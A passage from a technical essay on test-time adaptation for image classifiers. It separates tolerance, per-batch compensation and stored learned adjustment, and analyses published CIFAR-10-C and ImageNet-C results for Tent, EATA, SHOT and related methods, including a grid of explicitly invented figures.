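3. Switch adaptation off. Score the frozen model and the stored model on the second half of the photographs under shift A, under shift B and with no shift.
4. Score the method's batch-by-batch correction on the same images, starting from the source model and discarding the correction after each batch.

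The adaptation and test sets have to contain different photographs, because CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply every corruption to the same set of images. Otherwise, a model tested on a foggy picture might already have adapted to a noisy copy of it.

| Source of the accuracy | Second half, shift A | Second half, shift B | Second half, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | The frozen model already does well, and the stored model does no better | The same | The same |
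| Compensation | Accuracy rises only while the system recomputes the correction | The same, using B's own images | Little change |
| Learned adjustment | The stored model beats the frozen one | A gain if the adjustment is general, no gain or a loss if it is specific to A | Often a loss |

The numbers in the next grid are invented. They are for a method that adds a second task to source training, then adapts the model's normalisation statistics and some of its weights at test time.

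| Model (invented figures) | Noise (A) | Fog (B) | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, frozen | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| The method's source model, frozen | 58 | 64 | 90 |
| The same, statistics recomputed for each batch | 68 | 71 | 89 |
| The same, statistics stored from noise | 67 | 59 | 85 |
| The same, statistics and trained weights stored from noise | 74 | 61 | 84 |

A paper might report this as a gain of 24 points, from 50% to 74%. Eight of those points are tolerance, because the method's source model scores 58% without adaptation. The other 16 are learned adjustment, with nine from the stored statistics and seven from the trained weights. The recovered share is $(74-58)/(90-58)=50\%$.

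Recomputing the statistics gives ten points of compensation, which can't be added to the nine from stored statistics because both make much the same correction. On fog, the stored model scores three points below its frozen version, so most of what it learned is specific to noise. The statistics cause that loss, while the trained weights add two points. With 5,000 images in each half, as in CIFAR-10-C, a one-point difference could easily be chance.

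Tolerance and compensation can overlap in the same way. *Learning Less Generalizable Patterns with an Asymmetrically Trained Double Classifier* (Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues, 2022) reports results for networks trained on one visual style from PACS and tested on another. Plain training scored 52.0%, and a method that diversifies the style of the training images scored 59.9%. With statistics taken from the test images, the two scored 66.1% and 66.3%, so the lead shrank from 7.9 points to 0.2. Diversifying the style and using test-image statistics probably correct the same differences in texture. Another style-based method kept a lead of 5.2 points, so researchers have to measure the overlap for each pair of methods.

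### What can spoil the test

If shifts A and B are too similar, a gain on B is weak evidence of general learning. Gaussian noise and shot noise both add fine grain to an image, so a model that adapts to one should do better on the other. Pairing noise with fog is more informative, and using several B shifts is better still.

Class frequencies can also produce a misleading result. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) recomputed a network's normalisation statistics from CIFAR-10-C images of a single class, and accuracy fell below 50%. It stayed high when they left the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers unchanged, which suggests that statistics in the later layers depend most on which classes are present. A stored state can therefore contain information about class frequencies as well as the corruption. If both halves have equal numbers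 of each class, any method that assumes balanced classes has an advantage. Scoring the stored model again on an unbalanced sample of the second half would expose the problem.

The most common flaw in published tests is that the model keeps adapting while researchers score it, so the result mixes what the model had stored with what it picked up during the test. Switching adaptation off can also mislead, because a stored model that fails may only need better normalisation statistics. This was probably true of the methods that dropped to chance in the timing experiments once they stopped adapting.

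### The condition-level study of CIFAR-10-C

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* covers part of this protocol. It compares a frozen network against recomputed statistics, Tent and a reimplementation of EATA on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at all five severities. Each of the 75 conditions has 10,000 images in batches of 200. Every method starts each condition from a fresh copy of the source model, a wide 28-layer ResNet.

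The frozen network averaged 73.5%. Recomputing the normalization statistics raised this by 12.17 points and Tent raised it by 13.29, so about nine tenths of Tent's gain needs no gradient steps.

| Conditions | Gain from recomputed statistics | Gain from Tent | First gain as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 12.17 | 13.29 | 92% |
| Severity 1 | 3.47 | 3.97 | 87% |
| Severity 5 | 23.07 | 24.93 | 93% |
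| Noise | 25.94 | 27.95 | 93% |
| Blur | 14.40 | 15.42 | 93% |
| Digital | 7.26 | 8.37 | 87% |
| Weather | 4.55 | 5.10 | 89% |

Noise and blur make up seven of the 15 corruptions but account for about three quarters of the total gain from recomputed statistics. The frozen network had its lowest accuracy, 27.1%, on impulse noise at severity 5. Recomputing the statistics raised this to 63.7%, and Tent raised it to 67.0%.

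Tent's average gain was larger than that of recomputed statistics at every severity and in every category, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. The study warns against ranking the three methods because the 95% intervals for their gains overlap (9.40 to 15.10 for recomputed statistics and 10.28 to 16.29 for Tent), but this is too cautious. Those intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions leave much more to recover than others. All the methods faced the same conditions, so a paired comparison of Tent with recomputed statistics would remove that variation.

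Recomputed statistics don't always account for nine tenths of Tent's gain. In Niu and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C at severity 5, they account for only 63%. One reason may be that Tent takes more gradient steps there, almost 800 per condition with 50,000 images in batches of 64, compared with 50 for 10,000 images in batches of 200. But ImageNet-C also has 100 times as many classes as the smaller dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

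Adaptation reduced accuracy in a few of the 75 conditions, mostly mild ones. Tent did harm in six: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Recomputed statistics and EATA each did harm in the same six and in fog at severity 2. The frozen network was already at least 90% accurate in these conditions, and the losses were small. For brightness at severity 1, for example, Tent lost 1.14 points and recomputed statistics lost 0.79.

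The cause may be training augmentation rather than the brightness itself. When Burns and Steinhardt recomputed statistics on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8%. They traced the drop to random crops padded with black in the training images, which changed the stored averages. The test images had no padding. When they computed the statistics from test images cropped in the same way, accuracy returned to 94.8%. The later study's 75 conditions don't include uncorrupted images, so they don't show whether its network had the same problem.

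The study also ran a continuous stream of 256 batches at severity 5, in which Gaussian noise and motion blur each returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. Tent's accuracy on noise rose from 74.4% on the first appearance to 76.4% on the second, but this may not be learned adjustment that survived the interval. Accuracy with recomputed statistics was exactly 72.46% both times, so the second appearance probably reused the same images in the same batches, and Tent may have benefited from having already trained on them. On motion blur, Tent gained only 0.15 points.

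### Why EATA looked inactive

EATA gained 12.25 points in this study, and across conditions it differed from recomputed statistics by only 0.09 points on average. The study suggests that EATA's reliability filter leaves it too few samples to learn from. A simpler explanation is that the study used settings meant for ImageNet.

EATA treats an image as redundant unless $\cos(p,m)$ is below a threshold, where $p$ is the image's prediction and $m$ is the running average. Suppose earlier predictions were spread evenly over $K$ classes, so that every entry of $m$ is $1/K$. Then

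$$\cos(p,m)=\frac{p\cdot m}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}=\frac{1/K}{\lVert p\rVert/\sqrt K}=\frac{1}{\sqrt K\,\lVert p\rVert}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt K},$$

because the length of a probability vector is at most 1. With 1,000 classes the smallest possible similarity is 0.03, so a threshold of 0.05 lets confident predictions through. With ten classes the smallest possible similarity is 0.32, and the same threshold rejects every image.

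Niu and colleagues set EATA's similarity threshold to 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10, but the later study used 0.05 on CIFAR-10-C. The first batch still passes because there is no average to compare it with, but after that an image could pass only if its class made up less than about 2% of the average prediction. EATA therefore probably took one useful gradient step per condition and then did little more than recompute its statistics. The study also set the weight of EATA's anchor penalty to 2,000, the ImageNet value, although Niu and colleagues used 1 for CIFAR-10.

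Niu and colleagues used their own settings and a 26-layer ResNet, and found that about 8,150 of every 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images passed the filters. EATA's average error was 19.7%, slightly lower than Tent's 20.2%. The finding that EATA becomes inactive is therefore very likely due to the settings rather than the method. Rerunning the 75 conditions with a threshold of 0.4 and an anchor weight of 1 would test this.

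### Accuracy on source images after adaptation

Niu and colleagues adapted models to corrupted ImageNet images and then measured their accuracy on clean ones. Tent lost accuracy on clean images even when they reset it before each new corruption. Without resets, its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell towards zero after three corruptions. EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level throughout.

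The models kept adapting while Niu and colleagues tested them on clean images. This makes Tent's collapse more convincing, since Tent failed despite a chance to recover. EATA's result is harder to interpret, because the stored model may have been worse than its score suggests and then improved during the test. Scoring the stored model with adaptation switched off would settle the question.

### Transfer between shifts

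In continual learning, researchers measure whether earlier tasks help with later ones. Nguyen, Qiao and Peng (2024), in *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, apply the idea to a sequence of $N$ shifts. Their *forward transfer* is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N}\Big[R(T_t\mid T_1,\dots,T_t)-R(T_t\mid T_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is accuracy on shift $T_t$ after adapting to the shifts listed behind the bar. A positive value means that adapting to the earlier shifts helped. A negative value means that the model would have done better starting afresh.

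The table gives forward transfer in percentage points over the 15 corruptions at severity 5. Nguyen and colleagues' method places an extra classifier after the main one and uses source training to prepare the network for entropy minimisation.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation training | −4.4 | −12.6 | −11.2 |
| Tent | −31.1 | −2.3 | −12.6 |
| CoTTA | −7.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
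| Proposed method | 0.6 | 0.2 | −12.3 |

Most values are negative, and the positive ones are small. On a longer sequence of 135 gradually changing conditions from CIFAR-10-C, Tent's forward transfer was −72.8 points. At the end, its average accuracy over all conditions was 11.4%, close to chance for ten classes.

Small batches explain part of this. The CIFAR tests used batches of 32, and Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was 22.5% with batches of 128 but 50.3% with batches of 16. The formula also lets the model adapt to the current shift before its score counts, so it measures whether old adjustments help new learning. The protocol's column for shift B instead tests how well a model adapted to noise handles fog straight away. The experiment by Marsden and colleagues described earlier is closer to that test, and it found gains on similar corruptions and losses on different ones.

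A related comparison removes only the stored state. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all severities, Niu and colleagues measured errors of 22.8% for a frozen network with a rotation task, 21.5% when it reset after each image and 15.6% when it kept its updates. So 5.9 of the 7.2 points gained depended on changes carried over from earlier images. This is good evidence for learned adjustment within one corruption, although the negative transfer above suggests that the adjustment doesn't extend far beyond that corruption.

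### Stored and mismatched statistics

The clearest published example of learned adjustment comes from normalisation statistics. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) computed statistics from 32 images of each corruption and severity, stored them, and scored the network on the whole corrupted test set. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. Schneider and colleagues had reached 50.7% with statistics from all 50,000 images, so 32 images were enough for about four fifths of that gain. The gain counts as learned adjustment because nearly all the scored images were new to the model.

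Benz and colleagues also trained a small network on each corruption directly to estimate how much accuracy was left to gain. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 3.

| Corruption | Frozen | Statistics from 32 images | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 |
| Motion blur | 65.9 | 75.6 | 90.4 |
| Snow | 76.7 | 70.4 | 90.0 |
| Brightness | 90.4 | 82.6 | 91.6 |

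New statistics closed about half of the gap on noise. On brightness, the gap was only one point, and the new statistics lowered performance by almost eight points, probably in part because of sampling error.

Statistics can also be wrong because the shift affects only part of the image. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the outer part of CIFAR-10 images, leaving a quarter of the area visible. The frozen network scored 65.0%, and recomputing its statistics lowered its score to 52.5%. In the channels they examined, the border was darker than a normal image in an early layer and brighter in a later one, so matching the averages distorted the scale of the part that still showed the object.

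None of these experiments stores statistics from one corruption and applies them to another. But Benz and colleagues found that, in one layer of a ResNet-50, statistics were more similar between different photographs with the same corruption than between clean and corrupted photographs. This explains why stored statistics work on new images with the same corruption, and it suggests that they would work poorly on a different one.

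### Do adapted models stay on the accuracy line?

Ordinary frozen models often fall on a line in a plot of accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on source data. If adapted models stayed on that line, their gains would look like general improvements in accuracy, whereas rising above it would suggest something specific to the shift. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that adaptation changes the line itself.

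On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, frozen models showed only a weak linear relationship between source accuracy and shifted accuracy. Networks with source accuracies between 92% and 95% scored anywhere from 10% to 50% on the noisy images. After adaptation with recomputed statistics or Tent, source accuracy explained at least 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. On tissue slides from Camelyon17, Tent raised this share from 33% to 97%. The slope and intercept of the line relating the two accuracies differed between methods.

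A result for two classes suggests why. Suppose the features of the classes are normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$, and a linear classifier has weights $\theta$. Its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

If a shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma^2$, it multiplies the expression inside $\Phi$ by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the accuracies before and after the shift therefore gives a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. For example, if a shift halves the distance between ravens and gulls on every feature, the brightness classifier falls from $\Phi(2)=97.7\%$ to $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ and the bill-shape classifier from $\Phi(1.5)=93.3\%$ to $\Phi(0.75)=77.3\%$. Both classifiers lie on a line with slope 0.5. If the shift also changed the direction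 of the means or the shape of the covariance, it would affect each classifier differently and there would be no exact line.

Kim and colleagues measured this in real networks. In frozen models, the class means for clean and noisy images had an average cosine similarity of 0.69. Recomputing the statistics raised it to 0.99, so the remaining shift was mostly a change of scale. The line is therefore evidence of realigned features, but it doesn't distinguish compensation from learned adjustment. The slope was 0.76 with recomputed statistics and 0.78 with Tent, which fits the finding that Tent adds little to recomputed statistics on CIFAR-10-C. Kim and colleagues also scored the models while the models were still updating, so the points don't represent stored states.

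T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, produced a weaker linear trend, as did models without batch normalisation. Where the trend is strong, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line as accuracy. This rate can be measured without target labels, so it can be used to estimate target accuracy. On Camelyon17, the average error of such estimates fell from about 13 points for frozen models to about 2 after Tent. The same approach sometimes chooses poor settings. On ImageNet-C, it picked a learning rate for Tent that was 9.7 points worse than the best one.

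### What researchers have measured so far

The next table applies the protocol to each family of methods. "Partly" marks experiments that had no split between adaptation and test images, let the model keep adapting during the test, or differed from the protocol in some other way. "Open" marks cells that no experiment described so far fills.

| Family | Second half, shift A | Second half, shift B | No shift |
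|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and varied training data | No stored change, by design | No stored change, by design | No stored change, by design |
| Statistics recomputed for each batch | No stored change, by design | No stored change, by design | Measured while recomputing: losses of 0.5 to 3.5 points |
| Statistics stored from A | Measured: a gain of 9.5 points on ImageNet-C | Open | Open |
| Entropy minimisation | Measured: a gain of 12.4 points on noise | Partly: gains on similar corruptions, losses on others | Partly: losses, up to collapse |
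| SHOT | Measured: a gain of 10.2 points from 128 noisy images | Open | Open |
| Rotation training with kept updates | Partly: 5.9 points depend on earlier images | Partly: negative transfer | Open |
| Views and prompts with resets | No stored change, by design | No stored change, by design | No stored change, by design |
| Caches of past images | Partly: a gain of 12 points on satellite images | Open | Open |
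| Averaged teachers and anchors | Partly: gains on some streams | Partly: transfer between −7.5 and 1.5 points for CoTTA | Partly: little loss for EATA |

The evidence for entropy minimisation in the first column is especially strong, because Press and colleagues found a gain on held-out images even when Tent adapted only to images the model had misclassified. For views, the more useful test is within a single image, where the gradient step barely changed the averaged prediction. The open cells in the last two columns would be easy to fill, since they require only scoring a stored model on more images.

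### Does the distinction matter in use?

Suppose two systems score 74% on a noisy test set, one by recomputing its statistics and the other by applying a stored adjustment. As in the raven and gull example, the first may fail when images arrive one at a time, and the second may fail when the noise stops. If a third system scores 74% through tolerance alone, its owner can avoid the extra computation and the risk of collapse that come with adaptation.

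The distinction also affects whether earlier safety checks still apply. Maharana and colleagues describe what a model forgets as generalisation that it "was validated to have before deployment". A hospital that approved a classifier after testing it on several scanners can restore exactly that classifier by discarding a temporary correction. A stored adjustment creates a model that nobody has tested on the other scanners, and negative transfer between corruptions is a good reason to test it on them.

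The opposing view is that users need correct answers and have no reason to care what produces them. RDumb regularly erased everything it had learned, yet it outperformed methods that retained what they learned for longer. Style augmentation and new statistics also overlap in their effects, so there is sometimes no single correct way to divide a gain among causes. On this view, a developer should measure each system's accuracy on the stream it will face and choose the one that scores highest.

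That advice is sound when the test stream matches real use in batch size, class order, sequence of shifts and length. A developer with such a stream doesn't need the protocol to choose between two finished systems. But most published tests use large, shuffled batches with one corruption at a time, and a developer can't tell from accuracy on those tests which system will cope when conditions change. In the invented grid, the model with recomputed statistics scores six points lower than the stored model on noise and ten points higher on fog. A developer who tested only on noise would pick the wrong system for a camera that also has to work in fog.
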